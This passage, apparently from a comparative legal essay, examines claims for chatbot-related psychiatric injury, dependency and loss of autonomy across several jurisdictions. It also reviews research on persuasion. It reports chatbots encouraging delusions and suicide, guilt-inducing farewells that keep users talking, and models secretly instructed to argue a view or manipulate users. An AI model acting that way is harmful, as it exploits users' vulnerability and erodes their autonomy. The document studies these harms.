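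These large numbers come from software that classified what people typed, not from doctors' diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking were common long before chatbots, and about one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide each year. Any service with 800 million users would therefore include many people with these problems. It would be more informative to know how often users who were well at first became ill, and whether this happened more often than among similar people who did not use chatbots.

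In 2026 a team at Aarhus University, including the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, reported searching the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. They found 38 whose use of chatbots appeared to have had harmful consequences, most commonly worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots. These people were already psychiatric patients, so the records are better evidence that a chatbot can aggravate an illness than that it can start one.

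Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco described a possible new case in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the chat log, the chatbot encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital with medication. She had also been taking prescribed stimulants and had gone without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Her case resembles what Mariah Hill alleges, and a court would have the same difficulty separating the chatbot's effect from other possible causes.

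The illness may also come first. Mania makes people sleep less, talk more and pursue grand projects, so someone entering a manic episode may start spending 14 hours a day with a chatbot. The chatbot may then prolong or worsen the episode. On present evidence, it is more plausible that chatbots aggravate an illness than that they cause a new one in a person with no vulnerability, though the case reports do not rule out the second possibility. English law compensates for aggravation, but only for the extra harm.

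The statistics are more useful to claimants on foreseeability. A company that has estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis can hardly argue that it could not foresee such users. In Canada or Germany, the estimate would help show that the company should have designed its product with them in mind. An English court that followed *Sutherland v Hatton* would still ask what the company knew, or should have known, about the individual claimant.

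## Psychiatric injury to relatives and witnesses

A sister who falls ill while watching a user's delusional illness has to bring her own claim, even if the user wins compensation, and in England she will almost certainly lose. The common law does not generally compensate one person for the effects of another's injury or death, however severe those effects are. *The Supreme Court looks de Novo at Secondary Victim claims* (Lloyd and Bagot, 2024) identifies two exceptions: claims under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, which arise only after a death, and claims by secondary victims. Like users, secondary victims normally need to have a recognised psychiatric illness to claim.

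### Presence at the scene

In *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1982), a mother was at home two miles away when her husband and children were in a car crash. A neighbour told her about an hour later. At the hospital she learned that one daughter was dead and saw the others injured, distraught and still covered in oil and dirt. The House of Lords allowed her claim. Lord Wilberforce thought it would be unjust to treat her differently from a mother at the roadside, because she had come upon the "immediate aftermath", but he considered her claim to be at the limit of what the law could allow.

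The police admitted negligence for the fatal crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989, but in *Alcock and Others v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991) the House of Lords rejected all ten relatives' claims before it for psychiatric injury. The case made the limits on such claims clearer. A claimant must have had a close tie of love and affection with the victim, been present at the accident or its immediate aftermath, and fallen ill from perceiving it directly rather than hearing about it.

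One claimant had been in the stadium and lost two brothers, but he had not proved that he had a close tie to them. Courts presume such a tie between spouses and between parents and children, but not between siblings. Parents who identified their son's body in the mortuary had come too late for their visit to count as part of the aftermath. Others had watched on live television, but the judges did not treat this as equivalent to being there because the pictures did not show recognisable people suffering.

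### What counts as an accident

These cases all involved accidents. In *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the Supreme Court had to decide whether relatives could also claim after witnessing a death from an illness that doctors had carelessly missed. Two girls, aged 12 and 9, were shopping with their father when he collapsed and died of a heart attack, 14 months after a hospital had allegedly failed to diagnose his heart disease. The court heard their case together with claims by the parents of a seven-year-old girl and the mother of a 20-year-old woman.

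The court rejected all the claims by six to one. The majority held that a secondary victim must have witnessed an accident or its immediate aftermath. It defined an accident as an unexpected and unintended event that causes injury, or a risk of it, by violent external means, which includes a car crash but not a heart attack.

The majority drew the line there partly to keep the law certain. An accident happens at a particular time and place, so a court can usually tell who was present, but an illness may last for minutes or weeks. Seeing a relative in an accident is also likely to be traumatic even if the relative is unhurt, whereas symptoms of illness vary from mild to terrible. A mother who is nearly run over with her child cannot sensibly separate fear for herself from fear for the child, a problem that does not arise at a sickbed. The majority added that a doctor's job does not include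 protecting families from seeing a patient die. It also did not want the risk of lawsuits to affect whether relatives are allowed to stay with dying patients.

The last of these reasons has little to do with chatbots, but the others could easily apply. At most, a company that provides a wellbeing app undertakes to look after its user. The sister has no such relationship with the company, and months of worsening delusions are even harder to treat as a single event than a heart attack.

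*Paul* removed some obstacles to these claims. Lower courts had required a "sudden shock" and a "horrifying" event. The majority rejected both tests and held that a long gap between the carelessness and the accident does not matter. Suppose a man rewires a lamp on a chatbot's faulty instructions, and months later his mother sees it electrocute him. If the company behind the chatbot is liable for his injury, she has a reasonable claim, because she witnessed an accident.

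### Whether self-harm is an accident

In March 2026, the High Court considered self-inflicted injury in *BJS*. A mentally ill boy of 16 left his hospital ward, climbed over a partition and fell several metres in front of his mother. *Secondary victims* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that the judge found the mother met every condition except the need for an accident. The boy had acted deliberately, though he was very unwell, and there was "no external involvement in the immediate circumstances". *BJS and the continuing challenge of secondary victim claims in clinical negligence* (Bevan Brittan, 2026) notes that her barrister had argued only that the fall was closely analogous to an accident, which the judge did not accept either.

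Rogerson questions whether someone so ill can make a deliberate decision, and points out that the hospitals had settled the boy's own claim for 70% of its value. If his act was deliberate enough to defeat his mother's claim, it is hard to see why it should not have defeated his own.

A parent suing a chatbot company might argue that *BJS* is different because the chatbot was an external influence, especially if it was encouraging the user up to the end. That is a better argument than the mother had, but it probably fails too. Words on a screen are not violent means, and the user still intended the act. Other courts are unlikely to be more generous. In *MIM v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals*, also from March 2026, a father became ill after a mismanaged birth in which his son was injured. Taylor and Cawley (2026), in *Secondary victim claims post Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024)*, report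 that the judge struck out his claim because he had witnessed a medical crisis, not an accident. (Their firm acted for the hospitals in both cases.)

An earlier case shows that a claim may fail even when an accident preceded the death. In *White v Lidl UK Ltd* (2005), a badly maintained crash barrier came through a woman's windscreen in a supermarket car park. Her mental state deteriorated, and months later she took her own life. Her husband, who had not seen the accident, found her body and became ill. The High Court held that his claim was bound to fail because his illness was not reasonably foreseeable and the suicide was too far removed from the accident. A chatbot company that had detected suicidal messages would find it harder to argue that a death was unforeseeable, but the English parent would still need to show that there had been an accident.

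### Rules outside England

California first took a more generous approach, then narrowed it. In *Dillon v Legg* (1968), a mother and her daughter saw a car kill the mother's other child. Under the rule then in force, the surviving daughter could sue because she might have been in danger herself, but the mother, a few yards further away, could not. The California Supreme Court rejected that distinction and held that liability should depend on whether the injury was foreseeable, considering the claimant's distance from the accident, what the claimant saw, and the family relationship.

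In *Thing v La Chusa* (1989), the same court turned these guidelines into requirements. The claimant must be closely related to the victim, be present and aware of the injury as it happens, and suffer serious distress. Maria Thing was nearby when a car hit her son, and she ran to the road and found him bloody and unconscious. She lost her case because she had not seen or heard the accident. In England she might well have won, because the law there also covers close relatives who come upon the immediate aftermath.

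Section 48 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* similarly covers close family members who perceive an event as it causes "sudden serious bodily injury" to a relative. The injury does not have to be an accident in the English sense, so self-harm can meet that description, but a delusional disorder cannot.

Canadian courts do not separate primary from secondary victims. According to UBC Wiki, they apply the ordinary rules of negligence to both, so the main question is usually whether mental injury to the relative was foreseeable. In *Marcena v Thomson* (2019), a British Columbia court held that a man's trauma from seeing a motorcycle hit his wife was foreseeable. In *Snowball v Ornge* (2017), an Ontario court accepted that even learning of a relative's death could support a claim.

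Germany's Federal Court of Justice has moved further from the English position. In 2019 it accepted that relatives can claim for illness caused by a patient's negligent medical treatment, which *Paul* rules out in England. In case VI ZR 168/21, decided on 6 December 2022, a father said that the sexual abuse of his daughter, which he had not witnessed, had made him ill. The court dropped its earlier requirement that a relative's illness be worse than the usual reaction of close relatives to such events, so a disorder that a doctor would treat as an illness is now enough. The claimant still needs a close personal tie to the victim, and the illness must be fairly attributable to what the defendant did.

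French courts do not require users or their relatives to prove an illness. Relatives can claim for their grief, or for the distress of seeing someone they love suffer, even if that person survives. They do not need a particular legal relationship with the victim, but judges expect proof of real affection.

### Four relatives

Suppose that a parent finds the body of a child who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it. Another parent knows how a child died but falls ill after learning of the chatbot's part from the chat logs weeks later. A deluded user's sister becomes depressed after watching the user decline for months. A fourth person's marriage ends because their spouse prefers a companion chatbot. The table is based on the assumption that the company was careless and that its chatbot caused the deaths and the delusional illness, although a user's own decision to die may break the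 chain of causation.

| Relative | England | United States | Canada | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent who finds the body | Fails | Usually fails | Arguable | Good claim if ill | Good claim |
| Parent who reads the logs | Fails | Fails | Arguable | Probably a good claim if ill | Good claim |
| Sister | Fails | Very unlikely | Arguable | Good claim if the two were close | Good claim if the two were close |
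| Spouse | Fails | Fails in most states | Unlikely | Fails | Unlikely |

In England, the first parent satisfies all the *Alcock* conditions if the discovery comes soon enough, but has not witnessed an accident. The second parent has not witnessed one either, and also fails the conditions of presence and direct perception. In *Paul*, the mother of the 20-year-old found a voice message after the death that had recorded her daughter's last minutes. If that recording was not enough to support a claim, a chat log will not be either.

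American courts would reject the first parent's claim if the child was already dead when the parent arrived. A parent who was in the room might succeed. The sister has a slim chance in California, where *Ochoa v Superior Court* (1985) allowed a mother to sue after she watched her son's untreated illness worsen in a juvenile hall. The sister would have to show that she understood at the time what the chatbot was doing to the user, which she might manage if she read the messages as they arrived, but not if she noticed only odd behaviour.

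In Germany, the second parent is in a similar position to the father in the 2022 case, since both learned afterwards of something done to their child. The company could argue that the parent was already ill with grief, but this would not necessarily defeat the claim, because an illness caused by news of the death can also support one. In France, the logs would matter mainly as proof of fault, since both parents have suffered moral harm from the death itself.

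The spouse has the weakest claim because their partner may not have been injured at all. In 1970, England abolished claims for enticing a spouse away. A few American states still allow "alienation of affection" claims against an outsider who destroys a marriage. But North Carolina, where these claims are best known, allows them only against natural persons, which rules out chatbots and companies. German courts do not award damages against a third party for breaking up a marriage, and France's highest civil court held in 2001 that a married man's lover was not at fault towards his wife merely because of the affair.

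The position changes if the chatbot made the partner ill, because California lets a spouse claim for loss of consortium, the loss of an injured partner's companionship and affection. In *Molien v Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis, and the marriage broke down amid suspicions of infidelity. The California Supreme Court allowed her husband's claim to proceed, holding that a psychological injury to one spouse could support it. An English court would not allow such a claim.

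### Wrongful death and bereavement

Relatives who cannot claim as secondary victims may still receive money after a death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (June 2026) reported that a mother was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. A parent can bring a wrongful-death claim without having seen the death or become ill because of it. The claim depends on what the dead person could have claimed, so it fails if the company was not liable to the user.

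In *Baker & Ors v Cambridgeshire And Peterborough NHS Foundation Trust* (2015), a family brought three kinds of claim against a mental health service after a man's suicide. His widow claimed under the Fatal Accidents Act, his estate claimed separately, and his son and daughter claimed for psychiatric injury from seeing his body. After *Paul*, the children's claims would probably fail, but the other two would be unaffected.

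The Fatal Accidents Act mainly replaces financial support that the dead person would have provided. Parents rarely depend on a teenager's income, so they may receive only funeral costs and a fixed bereavement award, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. Parents share this award only if the child was under 18 and unmarried, and siblings never receive it.

Other systems are less restrictive about who can claim or what for:

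- California allows compensation for lost love and companionship after a death, but not for grief.
- Germany has paid bereavement money to close relatives since 2017, with about €10,000 as a guideline. They do not have to be ill.
- Ontario lets close relatives, including siblings, claim for lost guidance, care and companionship whether the victim is dead or only injured.

The deluded user's sister could therefore have a claim in Ontario even if she had never become ill. In England she would have no bereavement claim even if the user had died.

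### Arguments for and against strict limits

In *McLoughlin*, Lord Wilberforce gave four reasons for caution: the number of claims, some of them fraudulent; a burden on defendants out of proportion to their fault; longer and more difficult trials; and the view that Parliament should decide on any extension. Considering a similar list in *Paul*, the majority gave significant weight only to disproportion. Judges have been frank about how much these limits rest on policy. In *Greatorex v Greatorex* (2000), a father could not sue his son for the shock of seeing him after a crash the son had caused. The judgment quotes an earlier judge's description of proximity as "artificial".

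The rule is open to the objection that it makes compensation depend on where someone was, even though a mother who learns of a death by telephone may become as ill as one who saw it. The majority in *Paul* accepted this and defended the rule as a rough but understandable way of limiting liability. Leitch disputes even that defence in *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court*, arguing that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the concept is less certain than the majority thought.

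The objection to requiring presence is particularly strong for chatbots. A relative can witness a road accident, but harm from a chatbot usually develops in private messages, and the family may learn the full story only by reading them later. Requiring presence therefore excludes nearly everyone, including those whose illness was easiest to foresee. Limiting claims to close relatives with a diagnosed illness would still exclude the thousands of strangers who might read the same messages in a newspaper.

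The Law Commission proposed something close to this in 1998. It would have kept the requirements of a close tie and foreseeable illness but dropped those of presence, direct perception and shock. Both parents and the sister could then have had claims, but the spouse whose partner was well could not. The government declined to legislate in 2009, preferring to let the courts develop the law. Lord Burrows, who had led the Commission's project, relied on that decision when he dissented in *Paul*. He would have treated the deaths as the relevant events and allowed the claims. The majority kept to the limits set in *Alcock*, which no party had asked it to change.

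## Dependency and distress without a diagnosis

The companion user, who spends six hours a day with a chatbot and has dropped friends, has no diagnosis to show a court, unlike the deluded user and the sister. In England, none of this user's losses supports a negligence claim by itself.

### Heavy use, attachment and addiction

A dependent user finds it hard to cut down on using a chatbot and gives up other things for it. Neither long hours nor attachment is enough on its own to show dependency. A novelist may draft with a chatbot all day and not think about it on holiday, and a widower may enjoy a nightly chat and still see his friends.

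Addiction in the medical sense requires more than dependency or distress. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* recognises gaming disorder. To diagnose it, doctors normally look for a year in which the person has had impaired control over gaming and has put it ahead of other activities despite serious harm. The classification does not list chatbot addiction, but a doctor might diagnose a severe case under its residual category for other addictive behaviours. The user could then present that diagnosis to an English court.

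Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used separate scales for emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and compulsive use with bad consequences. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who use companion apps, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Problematic use was highest in two groups, which the researchers called "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". A person can apparently be dependent and content, which makes it harder for a claimant to prove harm.

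### What a dependent user may lose

The most obvious loss is time, which users could otherwise have spent on sleep and friendships. Some users may also lose confidence in their own judgement, for example if they consult the chatbot before answering any message from a relative. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists reduced autonomy, poorer human relationships and lost time, money and attention among the harms that companions might cause. The paper mostly proposes hypotheses for others to test, but it also cites research on users of the companion app Replika, who often felt obliged to look after the companion's supposed needs and guilty about deleting it.

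Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the user's life with a world without the companion and with a world where the companion is more responsibly designed. A court hearing a negligence claim would make the second comparison, because it asks what would have happened if the company had taken care. If a careful design would have led the user to chat for two hours a day instead of six, the loss is four hours a day, and the user must still show that some of those hours would have gone to friends.

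### Experiments on dependence and loneliness

In a randomised study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person at random to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might explain both changes.

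People who talked for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and socialised less, at the end of the study, after allowing for their scores at the start. The regression coefficient for daily time was 0.10 for emotional dependence, 0.04 for problematic use, 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising. These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign the amount of time, and loneliness may lead people to talk for longer.

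The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, and their results were mixed. For the same amount of use, people given the expressive voice scored about 0.11 lower than text users on a five-point scale of dependence. People given personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own, but slightly lonelier. People given the expressive voice also used it for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. A comparison that holds time constant leaves out any harm the voice causes by keeping people talking, so it can't show that a warmer voice is harmless.

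Use in the study was also far lighter. The heaviest participant averaged 28 minutes a day, about a thirteenth of the companion user's six hours, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to an accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so many may have been chatting for the money.

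The Harvard experiments on guilt-inducing farewells measured how long people stayed, not whether they became dependent, but they show people failing to leave when they wanted to. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which someone had kept writing after a manipulative farewell. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% answered politely, in some cases reassuring the chatbot or offering to come back later. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, so they may drive some users away before they become dependent.

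Earlier work by De Freitas and others found that companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness, apparently because users feel heard. A company facing the companion user's claim would argue that the user was already lonely and that the chatbot helped. On the present evidence, a court could not easily reject that argument without details of the user's life before the chatbot.

### Why negligence law excludes these losses

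In *Reilly v Merseyside Regional Health Authority* (1994), a couple spent more than an hour trapped in a crowded hospital lift. They panicked and had trouble breathing. The Court of Appeal refused them compensation because these were normal human reactions to a frightening experience, not a psychiatric illness. Loneliness is at least as normal, so an English judge would almost certainly treat it the same way.

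Tort law does not compensate lost time either. A court that compensated a lost evening would have no obvious reason to refuse the people who lose time every day to delayed trains and badly run telephone helplines. Harm to friendships raises a further difficulty, because the law leaves adults free to choose their company. A possessive human friend who takes up all of someone's evenings commits no tort, even if the person's other friends stop calling.

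Judges also have no market price for such losses. Six hours a day for a year at £12 an hour comes to £26,280, but that ignores any pleasure the user got from the conversations. This difficulty cannot fully explain the exclusion, however, because judges value the same losses whenever a claimant has a recognised injury. Under the guidelines for psychiatric injury, English judges consider how the illness has affected relationships with family and friends. The suggested award for a moderate condition in the 2024 edition is roughly £7,000 to £23,000.

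If the companion user developed depression, friendships lost after it began could therefore increase the award, but earlier losses would not count, as with the deluded user's early spending.

### Lower thresholds in other countries

On the facts given so far, the companion user would probably lose even in Canada, where claimants do not need a diagnosis but must show a serious and prolonged disturbance. Someone who goes to work, sleeps adequately and enjoys the conversations has changed their habits, perhaps for the worse, but is not obviously disturbed.

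A more serious case could succeed. Suppose the user has tried to stop using the app five times in a year, sleeps four hours a night, has received two warnings at work and panics when the app is offline. A Canadian court could find a mental injury even if no doctor had diagnosed a disorder. The claimant in *Saadati* relied on friends and relatives to describe how he had changed. A companion-app user may have few friends who could do this, though former friends might be good witnesses. The user would also have to meet the ordinary-fortitude test from *Mustapha*.

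French law is more generous than English law. Since 2010, France's highest civil court has allowed healthy workers who were exposed to asbestos to recover for anxiety about falling ill. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Rothwell*. A French user of an AI companion could therefore claim for distress or isolation, but would have to prove that the company was at fault and that the loss was certain. German law does not treat dependency without illness as an injury to health. Most American courts would require serious emotional harm and a special reason to impose a duty, so a user who was dependent but content could not recover there either.

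### When a companion changes or closes

A dependent user can also be hurt when the chatbot is changed or withdrawn. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief after Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in 2023. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days, after users complained that they had lost a friend.

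Negligence law offers these users very little. It does not treat grief as damage, and a company does not generally have to keep providing a service because customers have grown fond of it. Users do not own their companions, and ownership would not help much in England anyway, where a careless driver who kills a dog must pay for the animal but not for its owner's grief.

Contract law is a little more promising. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1972), a solicitor booked a skiing holiday after reading a brochure that promised a lively house party, and spent the second week as the only guest. The Court of Appeal awarded him £125 for his disappointment, about twice what the holiday had cost, because the purpose of the contract was enjoyment. A subscriber could argue that a companion app also sells enjoyment or comfort. But the subscriber would have to show that the company broke the contract, and terms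 of service usually let the company change or end the service. Even if the claim succeeded, the award would be small.

A company that discovers that its chatbot fosters dependency ought to change it, but some users will be upset when it does. Making the company liable for their distress would encourage it to leave the harmful version running. It would be more sensible to expect the company to give notice and withdraw that version gradually. Knox and colleagues point to Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and left instead of dying. They suggest that a similar happy ending might reduce the distress of losing a companion.

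### The social media addiction trials

American claimants have had more success by alleging that an addictive product made them ill. In the first such case to reach a jury, a young woman known as K.G.M. sued the companies behind Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat for negligence and failure to warn. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which sent the case to a jury, records her testimony that YouTube's autoplay feature contributed to her addiction, and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression.

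The defendants disputed both the addiction and its effects. A therapist told the jury that "social media addiction" is not a recognised diagnosis and offered no opinion on whether Instagram had caused the anxiety, according to Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media addiction not recognized diagnosis* (2026). Defence lawyers blamed alleged abuse at home. K.G.M. had said that she lost interest in YouTube as she grew older, and YouTube's lawyer asked jurors whether an addict could say that, according to FOX 13 News' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

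On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors agreed that Meta's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm", but they did not have to say what the harm was. On the separate *Verdict Form* for damages, the question was simply "What are K.G.M.'s damages?"

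Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, says the $3 million was for emotional distress, anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia. Jurors may have given some weight to lost time or friendships, but K.G.M. presented addiction mainly as the cause of her mental health problems. The verdict is therefore more useful to someone made ill by dependency than to the companion user. K.G.M. was also a child when she started using the apps, and the question about Meta's duty to warn concerned danger to minors, so an adult would find it harder to persuade a jury.

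The verdict may be overturned on appeal. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June 2026 and that both appealed in July. A central issue will be Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl had told jurors to consider only the apps' design, such as endless scrolling, and not their content. That distinction would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because messages urging the user to stay are both content and design. But the company's own model generates those messages, so the company would have a weaker argument that it was merely hosting other people's words.

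Later cases have produced settlements instead of rulings. Two teenagers who blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders settled with Snap during the second Los Angeles trial, after settling with the other companies, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial over teen social* (2026) describes a deal that cut short a federal trial in August, but state governments, not individual users, had brought those claims. In June more than 3,300 addiction suits were pending in California's state courts and about 2,400 in federal court, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Settlements may bring those claimants money, but they do not establish that dependency is itself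 an injury.

### Chosen use and deliberate design

Critics of the K.G.M. verdict object that people choose how to spend their time. Calvert cites the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that television series and novels also use cliffhangers to hold an audience. The columnist George Will objects to shifting responsibility from individuals to companies. These arguments are stronger for the companion user, an adult who opens the app every day and may enjoy it. To award compensation, a judge would have to decide that the user's evenings would have been better spent elsewhere, and many people would resent a court that did so.

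The reply is that the company designed the product to produce the dependence. A companion app can detect a goodbye and answer it with a plea to stay, whereas a cliffhanger is the same for every viewer and does not respond when someone switches off the television. Knox and colleagues compare some companion designs to giving a cigarette to a person who wants one now but also wants to quit smoking. The person has chosen the cigarette, but that choice conflicts with the more considered choice to quit.

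The reply is convincing when the user has expressed that more considered choice. In a 2008 case against the bookmaker William Hill, a compulsive gambler had asked to be barred from telephone betting, and staff had agreed but then let him continue. The trial judge accepted that the bookmaker had a duty to carry out the exclusion it had promised, but not a general duty to protect gamblers from themselves. The man still lost his case, because he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers. A company that agreed to lock a user out after 10 p.m. and then sent messages at midnight might well owe a similar duty. But the companion user has lost only sleep and company, with no financial loss like the gambler's, which was about £2 million.

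The objections about triviality and proof are also weaker in such a case. Although an extra minute after one goodbye is trivial, 1,460 hours a year is a substantial loss, and the company's records would show both the hours and the attempts to leave. A rule limited to users who had clearly tried to stop, and whom the product had pressed to stay, would exclude most people who merely regret their screen time. English judges are unlikely to create such a rule after *Rothwell*, because they would have to treat lost time or isolation as damage. Parliament could create one, but it would have to decide how to value losses such as a lost friendship when the user is not ill.

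## Changed beliefs and loss of autonomy

Suppose a voter supports a plan for a nuclear power station near their town. The company behind a popular chatbot opposes the plan and secretly instructs the chatbot to argue against nuclear power whenever the subject comes up naturally. After six months of chats about bills, holidays and the news, the voter opposes the power station too. The voter has no illness and has lost no money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's political scenario is similar, though its user also becomes less tolerant.

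### What the voter lost

If a chatbot convinces a voter that a proposed power station would double local cancer rates, and it would not, the voter is now worse informed. A court can check that claim, but it cannot rule that the voter's overall opinion of the power station has gone from right to wrong, because whether a town should accept a power station depends partly on what its people value.

The voter may instead have lost some control over their own judgement, even if everything the chatbot said was true. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who sincerely supports abortion rights, debating the issue with Bob. She leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him into disagreeing with her. Breakey argues that she wrongs Bob because he has not agreed to a discussion on those terms and because she took away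 his chance to weigh the evidence himself. Her method also works only if he does not know about it. The argument does not apply to a salesman or a barrister, since everyone expects them to present one side, but the voter had no reason to expect that of a general assistant.

It is also possible that the voter lost nothing. People often change their minds after one-sided conversations with friends. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans either to discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models or to chat about travel. None of the models was instructed to persuade. The study compared the results with those of earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced material and discuss it in small groups. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction in both, which suggests that ordinary chatbot conversations can inform people.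 Unlike the polls, however, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

That finding offers little reassurance in the voter's case, because the voter's chatbot did have instructions to persuade. Loss of control best describes the voter's complaint, because that loss does not depend on whether nuclear power is a good idea.

### Manipulation for a person's own good

Suppose a smoker uses a chatbot for recipes, and its operator has secretly told it to make smokers quit. Every evening it says that the smoker's daughter must be terrified, though the smoker has never said that she is. It never mentions that people who quit often gain weight. The smoker quits, feels better and saves £5,000 a year.

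The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that most people find it implausible that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. If that were true, the smoker would have no complaint. Sunstein's *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) gives two grounds for a moral right not to be manipulated. The first, which follows Kant, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The second is that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than the person does, so their choices for that person tend to be worse. The first ground applies fully to the smoker. The second is weaker here because the operator turned out to be right, though it might have been wrong about someone who was also trying to stop drinking.

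Some writers are more tolerant of manipulation. Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, argues that well-meaning people should be more willing to manipulate others for good ends, because their restraint leaves the public to be influenced by those with worse intentions, such as tobacco companies. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because much of it merely eases social life.

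If the smoker had asked the chatbot to use guilt, few people would object to the same messages. The operator's wrong was to send them without asking permission, which it could have done. Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* locates the wrong in interference with another person, not in a loss of autonomy as such. A court could apply this view more easily, because it could examine what the operator did without measuring how autonomous the user still was. But it would be strange to award a large sum to someone who is now healthier and richer. An order to stop, or a token payment, would be enough.

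### Experiments on political persuasion

The largest experiments so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults. Models tried to persuade most of them on one of 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would add 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

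The models were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, but the settings that produced more claims also tended to make those claims less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. The errors do not seem to explain the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A voter who finds a false claim in a chat log therefore cannot assume that it changed their mind.

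Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot raised support for its candidate by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that effect lasted a month. Political advertising, by comparison, probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

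Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a chatbot may change people's actions without changing their beliefs.

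In all these studies, people agreed to talk about politics for pay. The voter's experience was closer to the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 points.

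The hidden arguments had little effect partly because they seldom came up. Four in ten people in the group never encountered one, even though the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Those whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. People also seem to have sensed some bias, since they rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. A company that trained its model to persuade, or gave it bolder instructions, might have more effect but would also be easier to catch.

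Manipulative techniques did not add much persuasive power. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, a model instructed to manipulate used such techniques in 30.3% of its replies, while a model given only a hidden goal used them in 8.8%. Both were more persuasive than written information cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Greater persuasiveness therefore does not explain why manipulation might be worse than honest argument.

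### Why negligence law finds no damage

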